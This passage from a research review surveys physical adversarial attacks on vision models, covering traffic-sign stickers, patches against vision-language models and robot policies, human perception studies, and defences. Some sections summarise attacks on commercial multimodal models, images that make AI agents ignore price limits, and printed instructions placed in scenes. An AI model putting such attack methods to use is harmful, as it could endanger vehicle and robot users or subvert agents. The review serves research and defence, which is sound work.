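Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from popular brands. They rebuilt three attacks that had transferred between research models, including the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two source detectors. The stickers were meant to hide stop signs or 25 mph speed limit signs. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

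Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source detector, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Those earlier rates also did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest earlier rate, 89.8%, never succeeded on any car, while the sticker attack, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time, produced one of the two successes.

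This is partly because many cars remember signs. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, three of the four cars still registered it as they drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could recognize the sign. Suppose there are ten such moments and the sticker works at each with an independent probability of 0.9. Its success rate averaged over camera frames, the usual measure, would be 90%, but the car would miss the sign only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. Over the same ten moments, a fake sign that works at each with an independent probability of 0.1 would register 65% of the time.

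Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not remember signs also resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition. Its detector may have used different features, or its camera may have weakened the stickers' effect. A test on a complete car can't distinguish these causes, and neither could Brown and colleagues' test with a phone app. The result does show that success on a few research detectors is a poor guide to success on a product, but it isn't direct evidence against robust features, because none of the three attacks was designed to use them. The attacks were from 2018 to 2022, and each combination had only three runs, at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons.

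A detector's failure may not change what a vehicle does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made detectors miss more than 70% of objects could still have no effect on a full driving system, which includes tracking, planning and control.

### Vision-language models

Wang and colleagues, who designed the coverage attack, tested whether it transfers to unseen vision-language models. They gave 100 of its altered images to MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA and counted an answer as a success if it contained the target class or a synonym. With normal prompts, the attack succeeded on MiniGPT-4 for 36% of the images when the model answered a question and 44% when it described the picture. On LLaVA, it succeeded for 32% and 41%.

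Both models use image encoders trained on captioned pictures, so the attack transfers to models trained differently from its source classifiers, as one would expect if the images contained widely shared features of the target class. The rates are also higher than the attack's 18% on an ordinary vision transformer, but the criterion is looser. The classifier had to rank the target class above 999 others, whereas a description that mentions several objects has several chances to include the right word. This may also be why descriptions succeeded more often than answers. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that a model describing a picture spreads its attention more widely and so detects the planted features.

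They then added the target class or related terms to the end of the prompt. Success rose to 57% and 65% for MiniGPT-4 and to 50% and 57% for LLaVA. They think the added words directed the models towards the planted robust features. But if a prompt about a picture of a swan ends with "teapot", the model may mention a teapot only because the word is in the prompt. Even "I see no teapot" would count as a success under the stated criterion, because it contains the target class. The higher figures therefore mix the effect of the image with the effect of the words. Running the same prompts with the unaltered images would separate the two, but the paper reports no such control for either kind of prompt. It also doesn't report that the images were printed for this test.

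Another explanation for transfer between vision-language models is that many of them contain the same image encoder, or close relatives of it. An attack on one then works on the others for the same reason it works on its source. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which alters images to make AI agents ignore price limits, includes a rough test of this. The attack's success rate was 82% on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper treats these rounded figures as preliminary, but a drop of 30 to 43 points suggests that much of the effect was specific to CLIP. The remaining success could still come from more widely shared features. Using two source models instead of one raised success on GPT-4o from 13% or 16% to 41%, and adding more models raised it only a few points further.

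A patch can also transfer within this family without using another object's features. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a physical patch for vision-language models that read infrared images. The optimization moves a person's features away from those of ordinary pictures of people, in no particular direction. CLIP then labelled the people as zebras, giraffes, elephants or frisbees, often with high confidence. The paper cites this lack of a target as one reason the patch works on encoders that differ in size and training data. If that is right, destroying the evidence for the true class is sometimes enough for a patch to transfer, and a confident wrong label doesn't prove that the patch resembles the object named.

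Digital attacks on commercial models now succeed much more often than results on thousand-class classifiers would suggest. They typically change a picture until its features in several open models resemble those of a chosen target picture, much as Springer and colleagues did in their test of shared representations. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reached targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no harder to fool. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports further gains from matching small parts of the two pictures as well as the whole. Closed models evidently have a good deal in common with open ones, but similar encoders and training data could explain this whether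 or not the shared features are robust. These results are also for image files, so they don't show whether the attacks would work through a camera.

Evidence with printed patterns is scarcer. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compared ordinary detectors with vision-language models that draw a box around whatever a prompt names, and found the vision-language models no less vulnerable to patches. Some of them drew a neat box in the wrong place rather than no box, an error that software using the output could easily miss. The patches were designed to survive printing, but the test was entirely digital and used full access to each model.

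*Devil in the Lens* (2026) used real scenes, with printed instructions in place of computed patterns. Readable text survives a camera well, and the models can all read it, but they can still ignore the instructions. Depending on the conditions, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 14% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0% to 43% on GPT-4o.

### A robust source for robot policies

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a vision-language model. It takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and produces movements. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to make one patch that would cause many such policies to fail. Their method, UPA-RFAS, is the most direct attempt to apply the idea of a robust source model to robotics.

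They first asked how much two policies have in common. If the target's image features are roughly the source's features multiplied by a matrix $A$, then a patch that changes the source's features must also change the target's:

$$\|\Delta_{\text{target}}\|_2 \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta_{\text{source}}\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change the patch causes in each model's features, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch any change, and $\varepsilon$ limits the part that $A$ doesn't capture. A fitted map of this kind explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. Lu and colleagues therefore measured shared features, whereas the detector studies mostly inferred them, but the measurement includes both robust and non-robust features. The guarantee also becomes useless if $A$ shrinks some direction almost to nothing, because $\sigma_{\min}(A)$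 is then close to zero.

Lu and colleagues imitate a slightly robust source model by changing the images instead of the model, because they considered adversarial training of a large robot policy too computationally demanding and likely to harm its performance. For each image, the method first finds a faint perturbation, at most 2 levels out of 255, that reduces the patch's effect on the source model's features. It then holds this perturbation fixed and updates the patch to increase the effect again. Repeating the two steps favours a patch whose effect is hard to cancel with small changes to the image.

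This only loosely resembles the worst case in the definition of a robust feature. Adversarial training changes the model's weights, but here the source model's weights stay the same. It therefore keeps all its non-robust features, and the patch can exploit any that the faint perturbation can't protect.

The ablation suggests that the hardening step contributed very little. The target policy completed 97% of its simulated tasks without a patch and 61.5% under the full attack. Removing the hardening step raised completion to 62.25%, a difference of three trials in 400. Removing the part of the loss that pushes the source's features away from their normal values raised it to 85.75%. Lu and colleagues also varied the strength of the faint perturbation. The attack was strongest at 4 levels, where the policy completed 58% of tasks, and weaker at 1 and 16 levels. This pattern resembles the benefit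 of slight robustness in classifiers, but differences of three to five points could easily be chance.

Transfer depended heavily on how closely the policies were related. A patch optimized against OpenVLA reduced task success from 98.25% to 5.75% on a policy fine-tuned from OpenVLA. On π0, which has a different design and different training data, success fell only from 92% to 86%, or to 83.5% with a patch optimized on real-world recordings. Lu and colleagues call the setting with real-world recordings "physical", but they measured success in a simulator. On a real robot, they ran three tasks three times each, and the patch made every run fail.

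### How much any patch would do

A robot can fail because something unfamiliar lies in its workspace, so these experiments need a control with an ordinary patch. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes one. The researchers recomputed the UPA-RFAS patch on a different source model, FastWAM, placed each patch beneath an object the robot had to move, and tested five policies in simulation. Three of these, including FastWAM, are world action models, which also predict how the scene will change. The table shows the share of tasks each policy completed. The last column gives results for the better of two patches that Liu and colleagues designed.

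| Policy | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | Best new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 81.0% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 66.3% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 49.0% | 24.3% |

A patch of random colours caused more than two thirds of the loss attributed to UPA-RFAS on the source policy, about half on Cosmos Policy, and 29% to 38% on the other three policies. UPA-RFAS did more damage than the random patch on every policy, so some of its effect transfers. It also did far more damage to π0 here than in the original study, which had kept the patch away from the objects.

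Placement mattered as much as the pattern. π0 completed 24% of its tasks with one of the new patches beneath the object, 50% with the same patch in the centre of the table, and 77% with it in the lower right. In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues put the patch beneath the second one, and the robot still handled the first object correctly in 87% of the failed trials. A patch that supplied strong evidence of its own should disrupt the policy from most places in view, but this one seems mainly to interfere with whatever is next to it. The new patches, like UPA-RFAS, push internal features away from their normal values without targeting any particular object, so they are not designed to use robust features of another class.

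Some evidence suggests that robot patches can imitate a recognizable object. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found that an earlier type of patch creates strong robot-like features at its own location and suppresses those at the robot's real position, so the policy in effect locates its arm in the wrong place. On the robust-feature account, such a patch ought to transfer well, since every policy has to recognize the arm. Lu and colleagues had noticed the same resemblance to a gripper but concluded that the patch had overfitted to one robot. In their simulated test on the fine-tuned OpenVLA policy, task success was 41.25% under patches of this type and 5.75% under their own more abstract patch. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to the resemblance, but resembling an object that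 every model recognizes was not enough to make a patch transfer best.

Making a robot perform a specific wrong action is a stricter test. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) used a printed patch on the wall to make a robot arm pick up a watch when it had been told to pick up a toy bee. This worked in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older method. In tests of transfer between variants of a single model, the best success rate was 12%.

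## Whether a visible pattern of robust features is still adversarial

A car in strange camouflage is still clearly a car. The coverage attack is harder to judge because it adds features of another kind of object. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can perceive robust features, but they treat this as a problem of stealth, to be reduced by trimming the pattern. The more basic problem is whether the picture is still adversarial. By definition, a person still judges an adversarial example correctly, but if a picture of a swan shows the features of a teapot clearly enough, "teapot" may be a reasonable answer.

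A pattern made of the teapot's own robust features should affect any classifier that relies on them, and people probably rely on many of them too. If the pattern also changes people's answers, the model hasn't made an error. If it changes only the models' answers, the models must be responding to something that people ignore or weigh differently, and it's no longer obvious why every model should respond to it.

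Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that adversarial examples need not be imperceptible. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the clean image, and they assume that their changes are too small to alter the true class. That assumption may not hold when the change is a visible pattern of another class's features.

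A mug with a sticker on it is still a mug, so researchers can use the object itself to decide the correct label. The coverage attack's prints are only pictures, so the correct label for the swan depends on what people see in the picture.

### Four kinds of visible pattern

The coverage attack most resembles a faint overlay. Suppose someone blends a picture of a swan with a picture of a teapot. If the teapot makes up one fifth of the blend, most people would presumably see a swan with a faint shape over it, and "teapot" would be wrong. At equal strengths both objects are present, and either label is reasonable if the classifier may give only one. At four fifths, "teapot" is right. An attack success rate counts the label "teapot" as a success in all three cases.

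A photograph of a toaster stuck on a banana raises the same difficulty. If the photograph fills half the frame, "toaster" fairly describes the picture, though not the fruit. If it's small, people would call it a banana with a sticker. Small photographs seem to have little effect on classifiers too. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper and colleagues pasted ordinary pictures of a target class into other photographs as patches, and the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. An optimized patch that succeeds at the same size must therefore do more than depict the target as an ordinary picture would.

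Butterfly eyespots, which inspired their work, are a natural example. If a bird takes the spots on a ringlet butterfly's wings for the eyes of a larger animal, it sees the spots correctly but misidentifies the animal. This explanation isn't certain, and one paper they cite is titled *Do animal eyespots really mimic eyes?* If the spots merely startle the bird, it may not have misclassified anything. The mimic octopus is a clearer case for machines. It copies the banding of a sea snake but not its shape, and a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a mimic octopus as a sea snake.

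The fourth kind is a patch that looks like one thing but makes the model predict another. It avoids the dilemma most directly, because the patch's appearance does not justify the prediction.

### Patches drawn by an image generator

To make such patches, Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that generates images of ImageNet classes. They altered the numbers inside the generator instead of individual pixels, so that the changes would tend to be shapes and textures a person could describe. They tried three main kinds of attack. A patch attack inserts a generated square, covering one sixteenth of the image, into a photograph. A region attack replaces part of the generator's internal representation of a picture, which changes about an eighth of the resulting image. A "generalized patch" attack cuts out the area that a region attack changed most and pastes it into another image. The square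 patches generally worked best.

The optimization searches for a change $\delta$ to the generator's internal values:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_t\big) + L_{reg}\Big]$$

Here $A$ inserts the generated feature into a photograph $x$ at location $l$ under a random transformation $t$, such as blur, rotation or a shift in colour. The loss $L$ is small when the classifier $C$ predicts the target class $y_t$. The average keeps the feature from depending on any one photograph, as it does for Brown and colleagues' patch.

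The second term keeps the patch from resembling its target. For a patch $p$, enlarged and viewed alone, it is

$$L_{reg} = \lambda_1 TV(p) + \lambda_2 L_D(p) + \lambda_3 H\big(C'(p)\big) - \lambda_4 L\big(C'(p),\,y_t\big)$$

Total variation $TV$ discourages fine detail. $L_D$ is small when the discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, classifies the patch as real. The entropy $H$ is small when a second classifier $C'$ assigns most of its probability to one class. The last term favors patches for which $C'$ gives the target class a low probability. The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ set the relative importance of these terms, and the optimization selects the class that the patch is disguised as.

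For $C'$, Casper and colleagues used adversarially trained models because these gave patches that were easier to interpret. Such models depend more on robust features, so the last term penalizes robust features of the target class. The method is thus nearly the reverse of the coverage attack, which searches for those features. If a disguised patch still works when printed, then a patch can work in front of a camera without visibly showing the target's robust features.

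The disguises are imperfect, however. One patch meant to be classified as a pufferfish clearly shows a crane, and the classifier labels it a crane when given the patch alone. But its colouring and texture also suggest a pufferfish, and these may dominate once the patch shrinks and the crane's finer details disappear. Casper and colleagues concede that a patch that resembles its target is "arguably not adversarial". They rightly add that people find a resemblance more easily once they know what to look for, which matters for any study that asks people about such pictures.

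They did not run their own human study. They counted a disguise as successful if the attacked network didn't assign the patch to the target class when given the patch alone, and they used another network's confidence to estimate how realistic the patch looked. They compared seven versions of the method, using 250 successfully disguised patches from each. The version that optimized pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues had, was the least effective. Discarding every patch that resembled its target may have removed some of that version's strongest patches, so the comparison shows an advantage for the generator only in disguised attacks.

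### Printed patches and unseen models

For the physical test, Casper and colleagues made 100 new disguised patches, printed the ten that had worked best digitally, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The classifier recognized all nine objects without a patch. With a patch present, its average confidence in the target class was 31%, more than half the average in the digital test.

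The standard deviation was 32 percentage points, as large as the average, so some combinations must have worked well and others hardly at all. The 90 photographs also share ten patches and nine objects, so they are less informative than 90 independent trials. The result shows that some disguised patches still work after printing, but the average would probably have been lower for patches chosen at random.

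Transfer was weaker. Casper and colleagues optimized patches on seven models together, including a vision transformer and two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and tested them digitally on an ordinary ResNet-50. Many failed, but a "sizable fraction" produced an average target confidence above 10%. The paper shows the best five of 64 for each of two kinds of patch. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, since two of the source models had the same architecture as the target. The patches avoid the dilemma, but there's little evidence that they transfer as widely as the robust-feature account predicts.

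### How a traffic light turns a bee into a fly

A generated patch might fool a network through some hidden detail rather than its visible shapes. Casper and colleagues therefore tested their interpretations of patches with "copy/paste" attacks. They generated patches that made the network mistake bees for flies, noticed that the patches contained coloured circles, and looked for a real object with the same feature. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

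The label "fly" is an error, even though the traffic light is plainly visible. The picture contains a bee and a traffic light, either of which could be a defensible label, but it contains no fly, and no one would take a traffic light as evidence of one. The network detected a feature that is really there and assigned the wrong label because of it. Coloured circles could still be a robust feature for "fly", much as green fields can be one for "cow".

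The context also matters. The patches that made the network classify bees as flies looked different from those that made it classify traffic lights as flies, which suggests that the network combines the circles with the insect already in the picture. Casper and colleagues also pasted bees onto pictures of traffic lights, and the network again answered "fly". They don't claim that these examples are adversarial. A picture with a bee pasted into it contains an insect, so "fly" is close to correct.

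It is unclear how often such attacks work. For most attacks, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects, and they show the six pictures out of 50 in which confidence in the target rose most. The 97% figure therefore shows that such an attack can work, but the average effect was probably much smaller.

The example shows that visible patterns can avoid the dilemma, but it does little to show that the coverage attack is adversarial. A traffic light has nothing to do with flies, whereas the coverage attack starts from real pictures of teapots and tries to keep the features that identify them. The case for calling the attack adversarial therefore has to rest on people still seeing mainly a swan.

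### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

In support of that defence, Wang and colleagues offer two similarity scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures $x$ and $y$ one small window at a time:

$$SSIM = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average brightness in each window, and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances, which reflect contrast. $\sigma_{xy}$ measures how closely light and dark areas coincide. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

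Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both pictures through a trained network and measures how much the network's internal activations differ, so identical pictures score 0. Its developers weighted these differences to match people's judgements about which of two distorted pictures looks closer to an original.

| Attack | SSIM (higher is more similar) | LPIPS (lower is more similar) |
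|---|---|---|
| Copy/Paste | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| TPA | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| CleanSheet | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| RFLA | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Coverage attack | 0.89 | 0.14 |

The coverage attack did best on both measures, including LPIPS, which it doesn't optimize. This is reasonable evidence that it changes the picture less than the other attacks. But similarity scores don't measure whether people can still recognize the original. If an attack replaced a swan's head and neck with a spout and left the other nine tenths of the picture untouched, SSIM would be about 0.9. Dimming the whole picture could lower SSIM much further while leaving the swan easy to recognize.

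The patch attacks illustrate the second problem. A patch can leave the object beside it recognizable and still get a low SSIM score, because nothing under the patch matches the original image. But the Copy/Paste score is low even for a patch. A square covering one sixteenth of the image should leave SSIM above 0.9, so apparently either the patches in this comparison were much larger or the attack also changed the rest of the image.

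Both scores also compare digital files, so they say nothing about the photographs of the prints.

### What people see

People's answers can change even when an attacker obeys a strict limit on the size of the perturbation. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed perturbations on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They showed 119 online participants the perturbed images for a fifth of a second each and asked them to sort the images into nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The largest perturbations in the main comparison changed colour values by a root mean square of about 20 levels out of 255.

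Perturbations from the ordinary model barely affected people. Those from a suitably robust model moved about 90% of answers away from the original category, and targeted ones led people to choose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The effect hardly depended on viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. Fading in a photograph of the target class, within the same limit on perturbation size, had no effect. Whether a faint overlay changes what people see thus depends on how the attacker computes it, and the overlays that did so were the richest in robust features.

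This is the best evidence that the dilemma is real. By the usual definition, most of those pictures are no longer adversarial. But it doesn't rule out every robust source model, because the effect on people depends on how robust the model is. The model that changed people's answers so effectively had a robustness of 3, and one with a robustness of 1 was much less effective. Springer and colleagues found that attacks on ordinary convolutional models transfer best from a source with a robustness of about 0.1. There may be a useful range in which perturbations transfer between models without changing people's answers, though nobody seems to have measured both effects on the same images.

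*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found the same problem in a standard benchmark. Its best CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 images when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label those images, and their answers indicated that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of the 727, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the classifier. The human raters were few and not very independent, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, but a sizeable share of the robust model's apparent errors were still reasonable answers.

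With ordinary models, the effect on people is far smaller. Elsayed and colleagues used ten of them, added a layer that imitates the blur of the human eye, and changed pixel values by up to 32 levels. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to interrupt visual processing. As a control, they flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it was equally strong but no longer matched the picture. Most people were less accurate with the upright version: 22 of 35 when choosing between cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

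Accuracy could still have fallen because the upright perturbation covers more of the features people use to recognise the object. In another test, both answers on offer were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's class more often than chance, so the perturbations carried some information about that class that people could use. Elsayed and colleagues report that people given unlimited time generally saw the original class, but their evidence was informal, mainly the example pictures and an email survey of 13 participants.

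*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. The researchers showed nearly 400 people per experiment two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 levels, people chose the version altered towards the class named in the question 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable bias. A network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. When people were asked to name single pictures, they made few errors even at 16 levels, so the pictures were still adversarial, although people weren't completely immune to them. The researchers also found no sign that a multi-scale version of SSIM predicted which perturbations swayed people, which is another reason not to use such scores in place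 of human answers.

The way researchers pose the question can create agreement between people and machines. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could reliably anticipate a machine's labels for many kinds of adversarial image, including some that resemble television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputed the significance of this finding. When its experiments controlled the selection of images and the answer options, agreement fell almost to chance. People can often guess which label on a short list goes with a patch of colour without believing they're looking at the object.

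### A study of printed patterns

Researchers studying physical attacks have mostly asked people how natural an object looks, rather than what it is. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had 126 people rate how natural vehicles looked in simulated driving scenes. On a five-point scale, the most natural of five attacks averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for unaltered vehicles. Naturalness matters for stealth, but people can still recognize an unnatural-looking car as a car. Li, Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 20 papers that claimed natural or stealthy attacks and found that 11 included no experiment to support the claim.

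A study of the coverage attack would have to show people the photographs the models received, after printing, capture and resizing. Each person should see only one version of a picture, since anyone who has seen the clean swan will recognize it again. The participants shouldn't know the target class, and they should have as much time as they like. Letting them answer with broad categories would help, because few people can name a thousand ImageNet classes.

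Viewers should be able to choose the original class, the target class, several other classes, "both" or "unclear". *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), which proposed a contest based on telling birds from bicycles, let its human labellers call a picture ambiguous and included only pictures that all of them agreed on in its dataset. Clean photographs would show how many mistakes come from the printing, and prints with an equally strong but flipped pattern would show how many come from clutter alone.

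An attack would then count as successful only if the model gives the target class and people still give the original. Suppose an unseen model assigns the target class to 44 of 100 photographs, but in 15 of those, most people also see the target or can't decide. The other 29 count as successes, so the adversarial success rate is 29%.

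## What defenses leave in place

Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore features that a small change can reverse, so it should stop a pattern that relies on them. A pattern made of robust features is harder to defend against, because the model still needs those features to recognize real objects and depends on them more after training. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason their coverage attack should still work after adversarial training.

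The argument is limited because features are robust only to a stated set of changes. A model trained against changes of 8 levels out of 255 has learned features that 8 levels can't reverse, but that training doesn't cover a black sticker on a white wall. Whether a patch can destroy a robust feature depends partly on how much of the picture the feature covers. In the earlier toy example, a patch that turns white into black over a tenth of the picture lowers the score for the bold light and dark halves only from 1 to 0.8. A swan's beak, however, takes up a few per cent of a photograph, so a sticker can hide all of it. An adversarially trained model may therefore fail against a patch that contains no robust features of another class.

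### Robust sources against robust targets

Springer and colleagues used ResNet-50 source models to attack ImageNet classifiers that had been adversarially trained against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, which allows an L2 norm of about 24, eight times the training limit. Targeted examples from the ordinary source model still failed to transfer to these classifiers, but success rose substantially as the source model became more robust.

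The training budget alone therefore doesn't determine whether the defence works. The examples from the ordinary source far exceeded that budget but still failed to fool the targets, presumably because the targets no longer used the features those examples altered. This is good evidence for the robust-feature account, though greater similarity between the models' gradients could also explain it.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, made a similar comparison with much stronger defences and a limit of 4 levels, counting any change in the model's answer as a success. With an ordinary source, the GHOST attack changed 49.4% of the answers of an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 0.5% of those of Swin-L, a highly robust transformer. With a robust source, the figures were 18.0% and 8.2%, so even the better source for attacking Swin-L left more than nine in ten of its answers unchanged.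 Across all the attacks, switching to robust sources lowered the success rate by about 35 percentage points against the ordinary target and raised it by about 6 against the robust ones. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained therefore can't simply pick a very robust source.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so one defence in the study combined a robust model with an ordinary one to reduce that loss. It ranked second on a leaderboard of robustness to attacks with full access to the model, but seven of the black-box attacks succeeded against it more often than against models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model causes this weakness because it resembles the models that attackers typically use to craft their attacks.

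### Patches and clothing

Training against small changes can also help defend against patterns that far exceed the limit used in training. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested defences for person detectors against the patch by Thys and colleagues and two clothing patterns that cover most of the body. The attacker had full access to the detector and could adapt to its defence. The table gives average precision in digital tests on one detector, Faster R-CNN; higher values mean a better defence.

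| Defence | No attack | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi (finds and masks patches) | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Training on changes of 4 levels | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT trains the detector on faint changes of up to 4 levels across the whole image, combined with patches on the objects that change pixels by up to 64 levels. Training on patches alone gave only 1.6% against the repeating texture, so the faint changes are very important. The clothing patterns probably exploit many fragile features, even though they are large and plainly visible.

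The benefit varies between detectors. Against the repeating texture, DN-DETR, a transformer, had a precision of 0.0% after training on faint changes and only 16.8% after training with PBCAT. On Faster R-CNN, PBCAT lowered precision by less than one point when there was no attack, and reusing gradients keeps its training time close to that of ordinary training. The only physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothing, whom the defended detector found in most frames. The clothing came from earlier studies, so it was not designed to beat this defence.

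Defenses that mask suspicious areas make little sense when the adversarial pattern covers nearly the whole person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) examined how a pattern's size affects defenses, then tested several of them against adversarial clothing, both digitally and physically. It found that one set of clothes defeated more than one method.

Wei and colleagues found that adversarial training also stopped their camera-agnostic patch. After training on such patches, the detector missed nobody in the photographs, and its precision without a patch fell only from 85.0% to 84.6%. But its precision on digital images was much higher with the patch, at 96.3%. The detector may simply have learned that this kind of patch marks a person. The photographs included no new patch optimized against the retrained detector, which an informed attacker would make.

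None of these patterns has to contain evidence for a chosen wrong class, so the results don't contradict Wang and colleagues' argument about targeted attacks. But they show that adversarial training can sometimes defend against a visible pattern that survives being photographed.

### The coverage attack's own test

Wang and colleagues tested the coverage attack against adversarial training and against DiffPure, which tries to remove perturbations before classification. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on average without a defence and more than 50% of the time under each defence, and it outperformed the four rival attacks.

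The comparison with the rivals is informative because all of them faced the same defences, but the absolute figure is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained the models for only five passes through the training data (epochs), with a perturbation budget of 16 levels, whereas Springer and colleagues trained even their small CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs. The main paper doesn't report how well the retrained models resist an ordinary perturbation, so they may still have relied heavily on fragile features.

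The attacker also knew the models, having used all three to compute the pattern. Strong adversarially trained models that the attacker had never seen would be a better test, and CleanSheet lost most of its effect on such models. The images were also digital files, and a pattern already weakened by printing might be less likely to survive a defence. But Wang and colleagues don't describe adapting the attack to either defence, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

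### How purification works

DiffPure comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It uses a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise step by step. The defence adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image, lets the model remove it, and passes the result to the classifier. In the usual notation, the noisy image after $t$ steps is

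$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;z$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $z$ random noise. The number $a_t$ starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as $t$ grows. At $a_t = 0.9$, a perturbation of 0.03 per pixel shrinks slightly to 0.028, while the noise has a typical size of 0.32, eleven times as large. The edge of a bold shape with a contrast of 1 still stands out at three times the noise.

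The diffusion model removes the perturbation when it denoises the image, because it redraws the fine detail to look like that of a natural photograph and is unlikely to reproduce the attacker's version. Adding noise isn't enough on its own, since a classifier that adds up thousands of pixels can still detect a faint regular pattern. The model tends to keep the outline of a teapot, however, because the outline remains visible through the noise and teapots are common in photographs.

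*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the choice of $t$ as a compromise, since too much noise erases the picture's content and too little leaves the perturbation. There may be no good compromise against a visible pattern, because noise strong enough to erase the teapot would probably erase the swan too. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes later versions that guide the reconstruction with additional conditions. If the incoming image is used as the guide, it could help preserve the attacker's shapes too.

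Purification removes detail that looks unnatural, which isn't the same as removing non-robust features. The faint, broad shading in the toy example is non-robust, since a tiny change reverses it, but it could pass through as ordinary lighting. According to the original paper, DiffPure also can't defend against colour-related corruptions, which are often as coarse as that shading. The coverage attack's survival is therefore only weak evidence that it consists of robust features. Purification is also too slow for real-time use, according to the same paper, because its running time grows with the number of diffusion steps.

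### Camera processing as a filter

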